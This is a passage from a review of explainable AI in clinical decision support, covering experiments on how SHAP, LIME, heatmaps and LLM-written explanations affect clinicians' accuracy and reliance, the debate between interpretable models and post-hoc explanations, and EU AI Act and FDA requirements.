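The study didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision. Only the 98 percent result measures a skill. The other two are opinions, and such complete agreement may partly reflect politeness towards researchers who were presenting a new feature.

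The cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP's bars and colours, but several found the axis labels and units unclear until someone explained them. Many also liked that the explanations fitted their clinical experience. One said of the top-ranked feature, a blood marker of heart strain, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." That comment shows the explanation was plausible, but a chart that misrepresented how the model worked would have earned the same praise if it had ranked that feature first.

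People's preferences between explanations may depend more on the format than on the method used to produce them. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which removes one feature at a time and records how the prediction changes. Members of the public and medical students found Occlusion-1 easier to understand and trusted it more. But once the researchers controlled for format, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart. The participants seem to have preferred text to charts, regardless of the method.

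### Accepting more advice

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested whether explanations change what clinicians do. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations made decisions about written cases, saw a system's recommendation, and then decided again. The recommendation appeared alone, with SHAP, or with SHAP and a clinical interpretation.

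The study measured acceptance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first decision − final decision) / (first decision − model's advice)

Suppose a surgeon plans to order 6 units of blood, the system recommends 2, and the surgeon settles on 4. The weight of advice is (6 − 4)/(6 − 2), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the surgeon ignored the advice, 1 if they adopted it completely, and negative if they moved away from it.

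Across all 63 clinicians, the weight of advice averaged about 0.5 for the result alone, 0.6 with SHAP and 0.7 with the clinical interpretation as well. Some groups changed much more than others:

| | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior staff | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents (doctors in training) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
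| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Senior staff gave the least weight to the result alone, but with the fullest explanation they accepted as much advice as residents did. In surgical departments, the differences in how much advice staff accepted were small enough to be due to chance, even though their average satisfaction score for the explanations rose from 18 with the result alone to 31 with the full version.

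Clinicians who accept more advice do not necessarily make better decisions. In the example, the surgeon's move from 6 units to 4 was an improvement if the patient needed 2, but left the order 2 units short if the patient needed 6. The weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases. The study compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which measures whether the clinicians ordered the right amount of blood. A persuasive but mistaken interpretation could have raised the weight of advice just as much.

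### Heatmaps and similar images

Two experiments measured accuracy in three steps. Clinicians first worked alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with the prediction and an explanation:

| | Brain tumour grading (share correct) | Age of a fetus (average error) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 82.5% | 23.5 days |
| With the prediction | 87.7% | 15.7 days |
| With the prediction and an explanation | 88.5% | 14.3 days |
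| AI alone | 88.0% | 9.4 days |

In both, the prediction brought a clear improvement, while the further gain from the explanation was small enough to be chance.

The brain tumour figures come from *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues. They recruited 35 neurosurgeons and trainees in Canada, 29 of whom finished. Each participant read 25 MRI scans and decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma (the most aggressive grade) or a lower grade. The explanation was a SmoothGrad heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced a neural network's output.

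Jin and colleagues blame the heatmaps' failure to help on what the maps left out. The maps showed where the network had found something important, but not what was abnormal there or why it pointed to one grade. Doctors therefore had little to help them recognise a wrong prediction. They switched answers only when they disagreed with the AI, so their accuracy rose to about the AI's level and stayed there. Poor fidelity is a less obvious explanation, because the team had chosen SmoothGrad from 16 methods as the one that best reflected the model's computation.

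In the other experiment, reported in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric doctor to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. The three rounds were at least a day apart. The explanations matched parts of the new image with similar parts of images from the model's training data and highlighted both.

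Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, six participants became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One of the four said that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions. A participant whose accuracy barely changed found that the highlighted areas were often unrelated to the image on the screen.

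Neither experience nor earlier attitudes to AI predicted who would benefit from the explanations. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped did tend to improve, but a hospital couldn't use those later reports to decide in advance who should see explanations. Nicolson and colleagues cite another study in which clinicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness didn't match its influence on their prescriptions, so such self-reports may also be unreliable.

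The explanations didn't clearly increase trust either. The weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71, which could be due to chance, and agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell slightly. Participants became a little more confident in their own estimates, though perhaps only because they were judging the images for the third time.

Nicolson and colleagues define over-reliance as moving towards the model's estimate when it is worse than one's own, and under-reliance as failing to move towards it when it is better. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common. On average, participants would have done better by copying the model. However, sonographers normally measure the fetal head rather than judge fetal age by eye, so the AI could help them more in the study than in routine work.

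### What happens when the AI is wrong

An average can also hide the difference between following good and bad advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues separated the two in experiments reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025) and published by *Nature Medicine* in 2026. In the first, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of each person's 12 photographs and wrong about the other two.

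The researchers randomly assigned people to see the prediction and its confidence level either alone or with one of three explanations: a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or text written by the language model GPT-4V. Because a separate image network made the diagnosis and GPT-4V only supplied arguments for it afterwards, the text did not explain how the network had reached it.

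| Shown with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

An explanation that helped people judge the AI would increase the gain from good advice and reduce the harm from bad advice. Here, both the gain and the harm increased. The written explanations made people follow the AI more often but apparently didn't make them better at recognising its mistakes. The differences between the overall changes could be due to chance, but the extra harm from written explanations, compared with no explanation, was statistically significant.

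Whether the extra persuasion helps depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the prediction alone, the text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. The AI was right in ten of 12 cases, so the net benefit was about 3 points. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right half the time, the text would leave them about 1 point worse off. The gains and losses would cancel out if the AI were right about 58 percent of the time.

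In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph without a medical history or a list of options. Working alone, they put the right disease first in only 11.5 percent of cases. The AI raised this by about 26 percentage points when it gave no explanation and by about 18 with a text explanation. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. The averages support this, but the 8-point difference could easily be due to chance.

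When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but the physicians got only about one case in nine right to begin with, so their accuracy couldn't fall much. Better evidence that expertise protects people is that 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

### Written reasoning in radiology

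The most favourable result for explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In this 2026 experiment, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others had advice from GPT-4, a much older model than today's best, in one of three forms:

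| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with comments on each | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the step-by-step version clearly beat working without AI. It also beat the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points, but the evidence for this difference was weaker after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

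Part of the advantage may come from better advice rather than better explanations. When asked to reason in steps, GPT-4 also changed some diagnoses and got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so the one additional correct diagnosis could account for up to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point advantage.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways. The step-by-step version still did best after they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right. But its advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where all three versions were equally right or equally wrong. This second test leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference, so it doesn't show that the reasoning was useless.

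They suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. The results support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses, which radiologists followed far too readily. Radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often with step-by-step reasoning and with the plain diagnosis.

It is also unclear whether the radiologists were checking the reasoning. Those in the step-by-step group accepted 91 percent of correct diagnoses when the reasoning was also correct, and 94 percent when it contained errors. They may have accepted good advice because they found the reasoning persuasive, without noticing whether that reasoning was sound.

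### Over-reliance with LIME and SHAP

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes a small study of LIME's effect on clinicians' decisions. The study was part of the work of an expert group convened by the UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA. Eight clinicians judged whether ten synthetic patients were at high or low risk of a heart attack, then saw a neural network's prediction, its confidence and a LIME explanation.

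The clinicians' majority view differed from the network's in six of the ten cases, and in five of those they switched to the network's view. Most of these changes corrected a mistake, usually one where the clinicians had rated a low-risk patient as high-risk. But in one case the network had wrongly rated a high-risk patient as low-risk, and the clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis to follow it. In practice, that patient might have gone without preventive treatment.

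Regulators in the group saw this as a possible sign of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The network's confidence score did little to guard against this, since it was 97 percent in both of two example cases that the group examined separately, and one of those predictions was wrong. Clinicians in the group also found the LIME charts hard to read, especially when they had to work out how several features combined, although the data scientists had thought the charts simple.

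*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with SHAP. Ten Italian clinicians each reviewed ten COVID-19 cases in which models had predicted whether the patient needed to be in hospital. They saw explanations from SHAP, a decision tree fitted around the patient, and a Bayesian network, and liked SHAP best.

Half of the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some were, but they still agreed with 86 percent of all the predictions on average. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted 72 percent of the wrong ones. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had done during the pandemic, which may not always have been the best decision. The clinicians also saw all the correct predictions first, which may have made them less suspicious of the later ones.

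Neither study can show how much of the over-reliance came from the explanations, because neither had a group that saw only the predictions. The test of Prescience, the system that predicts low oxygen during surgery, also lacked such a group. Nicolson and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a study of antidepressant choices, in which explanations for wrong predictions made clinicians' decisions worse.

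Explanations can also reinforce what a clinician already believes. Wysocki and colleagues (2022) found that health professionals generally welcomed explanations as a safety measure, but that for a significant set of them, explanations had negative effects linked to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports one's existing view. For example, a doctor who already suspects sepsis might notice the factors that raise the score and overlook those that lower it.

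### When two explanations conflict

SHAP and LIME often name different features for the same prediction, which might make clinicians lose faith in both. Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, explored this by interviewing 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses. The clinicians looked at alerts that a patient was about to deteriorate, each with two lists of the three main reasons. In one case, the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm was at the top of the first list but missing from the second.

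The clinicians did not much mind the conflict, as long as the alert was right. This makes sense if an alert is mainly meant to bring someone to the bedside to examine the patient. But both cases in the interviews used correct alerts. In real care, nobody knows at the time whether an alert is correct, and a clinician who treats the patient according to the wrong list could lose valuable time.

The interviews also suggest that explanations matter most when a tool is new. Clinicians expected to need them less as they learned from experience how well the tool worked, and some thought junior staff would need them more than senior staff. Experiments that last an hour or two can't test this.

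### Why the results differ

Much of the variation probably comes from how good the AI was compared with the people using it. When the AI is clearly better, people can improve just by copying it, so an explanation that makes them follow it more often will look helpful. This fits the results for the public, whose accuracy rose most with the most persuasive format. The neurosurgeons had already reached the AI's level before they saw a heatmap, so they could improve further only by spotting its mistakes.

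Most explanations don't contain the information a doctor needs to spot a model's mistakes. A SHAP or LIME explanation of a sepsis score shows which inputs the model used, but not whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor would need information the model lacks, such as how the patient looks or a recent change in medication.

It may also matter whether clinicians see the AI's advice before or after making their own diagnosis, though the evidence conflicts. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. When physicians saw the AI's advice and written explanation first, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. But that measure also counts doctors who didn't know the answer in the two or three cases the AI got wrong, and final accuracy was about the same in either order. Spitzer and colleagues, by contrast, cite research in which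 suggestions improved diagnoses more when doctors saw them before forming a view.

Small samples also make the findings harder to interpret. An experiment with ten sonographers, whose results ranged from a 7-day improvement to a 5-day decline, could easily miss a modest average benefit or harm.

Attributions may be most useful for catching bad inputs, such as the implausible respiratory rate on ImmunoScore's sample screen. None of the four accuracy experiments included this task. Researchers could test the idea by planting false readings in some records and comparing doctors who see only the score with doctors who also see its SHAP values.

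## Does clinical AI need explanations, and what does the law require?

Researchers disagree about whether clinicians need explanations of individual predictions. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read directly. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam would rely on thorough testing instead of explanations of individual predictions. Defenders of explanations reply that even imperfect ones help people find errors, give consent, contest decisions and take responsibility for them. EU and US law both call for information that helps clinicians interpret a model's output, but neither prescribes SHAP or LIME or sets a standard for an explanation's fidelity to the model.

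### Rudin: use a model that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues from four premises:

1. People who make high-stakes decisions need to know what the model computes.
2. A post-hoc explanation can't match a black box everywhere. If it did, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the black box.
3. Some explanations are therefore wrong, and readers can't tell which. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent.
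4. A readable model with the same accuracy usually exists, at least when the inputs are meaningful measurements rather than raw pixels.

Developers should therefore build the readable model.

The claim that a perfect explanation would equal the model is a strong objection to surrogates such as LIME's formula, but a weaker one to narrower statements. "With a normal lactate, this patient would score 0.15" is exactly true even though it leaves out most of the invented sepsis formula, and a developer can check a statement like that on any model by rerunning it with the changed value. Rudin's worry still applies to a doctor who sees only a chart and can't tell how accurate it is or which question it answers.

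A surrogate can also copy a model's outputs while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted the scores with a linear formula that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data. A hospital could make the same mistake if fever always accompanied high lactate, since a surrogate that used fever in place of lactate would reproduce the sepsis score perfectly.

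Rudin's best evidence that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones comes from outside medicine. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, yet three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about equally well. If each input had a 1 percent chance of a typing error, about 73 percent of COMPAS scores would contain at least one error, compared with 3 percent for a model with three inputs. This is an argument against long lists of inputs, which a readable model can also have. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on fixed data. Correcting the data produced larger gains, and this was easier with models the team could read.

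*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) cites a stroke model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, object that requiring explainable models can never raise the best achievable accuracy, because those models are a subset of all possible models. That is true, but the requirement might not lower it either, and no developer searches all possible models. The important question is how large the accuracy gap is on a given task. The earlier comparison of eCARTv5 with NEWS doesn't measure this gap, because NEWS isn't the best readable model that someone could train on modern hospital records. For images, the concept bottleneck experiments found no gap on knee X-rays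 and a clear one on bird photographs.

Rudin proposes two rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The milder one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The milder rule seems more practical for hospitals, since nobody would have to decide in advance how small a gap in accuracy counts as equal. It would also provide the missing comparison with readable models for products like eCARTv5.

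Neither rule removes the commercial obstacle to interpretable models. A company can charge for every prediction from a secret model, but it would struggle to do so for a model made up of three if-then rules that fit on a card. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and then making the model public.

### Ghassemi: test the model instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known case against explaining single predictions in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). According to Cinà and colleagues, they accept that explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour, but not that they help with one patient. Their argument has three main premises:

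1. An explanation can justify relying on a prediction only if the clinician can tell whether the explanation is sensible.
2. Clinicians often can't tell, so they fall back on intuition.
3. Testing a model on enough patients measures directly whether it works.

Hospitals should therefore rely on thorough validation. Babic and colleagues make a similar argument in passages quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. They say post-hoc explanations give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the black box better.

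Medicine has precedents for relying on results alone. Doctors prescribe metformin and many antidepressants because the drugs have proved effective, even though no one fully understands how they work.

Cinà and colleagues respond that the problem with explaining single predictions mostly affects images. When a heatmap highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the network recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. Body mass index and glucose have clear meanings, so if an explanation marks them as important, a clinician may be able to judge whether the output is sensible.

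This reply is weaker than it seems. The clinician knows what glucose is, but not how the model used it. The impossibility theorem showed that a clinician may not be able to tell from an attribution whether a higher value would raise or lower the prediction. A named input does let the clinician check that the recorded value is right.

A better reply is that validation at one hospital may not hold at another. One paper in Blackman and Veerapen's review describes a model for diabetic eye disease that surpassed specialists during training. When it was used at a hospital in Thailand, many images were too poorly lit to grade. The paper contrasts this with drug trials, whose results people often expect to carry over to ordinary care. Cinà and colleagues add that trials are slow and expensive, and that explanations could help developers discard implausible models before a trial begins.

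Blackman and Veerapen would address poor generalisation by having developers disclose how they built and tested the model, so that a doctor could compare a patient with the people in the training data. They point out that an explainable model can also generalise badly. That seems right, although a description of the patients alone would not have revealed the lighting problem.

Rudin gives the example of a neural network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which referred to the equipment and not the patient. Rudin thinks even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this fault. But the fault is in the model's general behaviour, where Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help.

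Nobody in this debate argues against validation, and Cinà and colleagues agree with Rudin that a simple, readable model should come first where possible. The disagreement is over whether to show clinicians explanations of a black box's individual predictions. The experiments in the previous section mostly found no clear gain in accuracy, which favours Ghassemi's side for now.

### Defenders: errors, consent, appeals and liability

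Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They consider explanations unnecessary when a clinician makes the decision, but they oppose black-box systems that make decisions alone.

Defenders argue that explanations let clinicians notice and override a model's mistakes, and often cite the model that treated asthma as protective. Alex John London, a prominent critic, replies that even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care if it had been given fuller treatment records. Those records would have to include some asthmatic patients who didn't receive that care. The more serious objection is that clinicians who see explanations still struggle to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

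**Consent.** Some defenders of explainability argue that patients can't choose a treatment freely unless they understand which factors led a model to recommend it. Critics reply that consent has only ever required knowledge of risks and benefits. Blackman and Veerapen compare a black box's output to the diagnosis of an idiopathic condition, one whose cause is unknown. They cite estimates that up to two in three patients have a symptom doctors can't explain biologically.

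They also argue that a doctor who has other evidence can explain the treatment without the model's reasons, and that a doctor who has none couldn't assess those reasons anyway. The second claim is too strong, because a doctor with no view on the treatment could still notice that the model had used the wrong body weight.

Patients may want something other than the model's reasons. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, suggests telling patients four things that a list of SHAP values doesn't contain: what the system recommends, what its confidence means in practice, where it performs poorly and what the alternatives are.

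A patient who wants to appeal a decision needs to know the reasons for it, especially when a model helps to allocate scarce resources. Blackman and Veerapen answer that the patient can question the clinician who made the decision, but this assumes that the clinician did make it. Ankolekar warns that a clinician who has deferred to the algorithm may just pass on its conclusion, and cites a study in which wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists reading mammograms, regardless of their experience. If this happens often, it becomes hard to distinguish a black box that decides alone from one that a clinician supervises.

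Unexplained advice can make liability harder to settle. A doctor who follows it and harms a patient may struggle to show in court that the advice was reasonable, while one who overrides it has no specific reasoning to rebut. Critics of this argument reply that courts ask whether the doctor acted with reasonable care, and that expert witnesses would need the model's training and validation records more than a chart explaining its output. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review from November 2026, describes the division of legal responsibility as not yet fully resolved.

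Blackman and Veerapen compare black-box AI with clinical guidelines because about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a doctor can read a guideline that lacks evidence and still see when a patient falls outside it.

A more useful test may be what an explanation lets someone do. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) frame the question this way in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, and note that a persuasive explanation may provide little evidence that a prediction is dependable. By that test, the case for explanations is strongest for specific tasks, such as helping a developer find a false cue or a nurse check an input.

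### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, including AI medical devices that an outside body must assess under EU device law.

Article 13 of the Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, as well as any features that help to explain its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret and override its output and stay alert to automation bias. A manufacturer could probably meet many of these requirements for a black-box model without explaining individual predictions.

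Article 86 of the AI Act gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, which include those used for emergency patient triage, eligibility for public healthcare services and health insurance pricing. It doesn't cover a tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, as many X-ray classifiers would be. Ankolekar writes that the Act gives patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations, but Article 86 doesn't seem to provide one for many diagnostic tools.

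The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind decisions based solely on automated processing. This right doesn't cover most clinical AI, because a clinician formally makes the decision. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, since the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their claim to an explanation.

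Rudin observed that the GDPR left it unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU's Court of Justice has since partly answered this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit check. It ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how the company actually used their data, and that a bare formula isn't enough. The court suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result, known as a counterfactual explanation, might be enough.

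The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The later date applies to AI in medical devices and other products that separate EU safety laws already regulate.

### What US law requires

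In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can check the basis of its advice for themselves. FDA's latest guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), isn't legally binding. It dates from 29 January and replaced a version issued about three weeks earlier.

Software must meet four criteria to qualify:

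- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a continuous glucose reading.
- It works with medical information, such as test results in a patient's record or published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

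A good explanation therefore does not change an image model's legal status. For example, a concept bottleneck model for X-rays is still a medical device, even if it is easy to interpret.

Urgent advice doesn't qualify either, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for it. The agency's examples show how much the time frame matters:

| Software | FDA's approach |
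|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
| Uses the same information to predict an event in the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care | Regulates it as a device |

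eCARTv5 and Sepsis ImmunoScore both look 24 hours ahead, so they would presumably stay devices even with perfect explanations. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the FDA has still not made clear when a decision counts as time-critical.

For software that could qualify, the FDA recommends identifying the inputs, describing in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, and reporting the results of clinical studies. It also recommends that the output flag missing or corrupted data. The agency adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the logic applied to the patient. For example, software could list treatments for kidney failure and show how the patient's details match the criteria in a practice guideline.

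A rule-based system can do this almost automatically. The guidance also allows machine learning, so it doesn't exclude black boxes outright. But a SHAP chart is a doubtful substitute for the logic, because it can hide the rule that produced the score.

Software that qualifies for the exemption isn't a device, so the FDA doesn't review it before sale. A misleading explanation could help a product appear to qualify, and no regulator would routinely test whether the explanation was faithful.

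The rules for language models may still develop. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### What evidence could a developer offer?

The AI Act and the GDPR name neither SHAP nor LIME, and nor do the FDA's recommendations for independent review. None of them sets a minimum fidelity score. Cinà and colleagues think it is too early to require particular techniques, and suggest asking developers to justify the one they chose. The tests described earlier could supply that justification:

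| What the law or guidance asks for | Evidence a developer could offer |
|---|---|
| Users can interpret the output (EU) | A trial with and without the explanation, including cases where the model is wrong |
| Clinicians can see how the logic applied to the patient (US) | For a rule-based system, the rule itself and the accuracy of each finding it uses; for a black box, removal tests with realistic values and a comparison with random features |
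| The output flags missing or corrupted data (US) | A test with errors planted in patient records |
| Users know the system's accuracy and limits (both) | Results from other hospitals and for different patient groups, alongside those of the best readable model |

A developer who displays SHAP values should also state the reference population, the units and how the software handled correlated features. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell how to interpret the values. But regulators may accept less. In its review of Sepsis ImmunoScore, the FDA accepted SHAP values as "correct" after a test that measured only whether they were reproducible.
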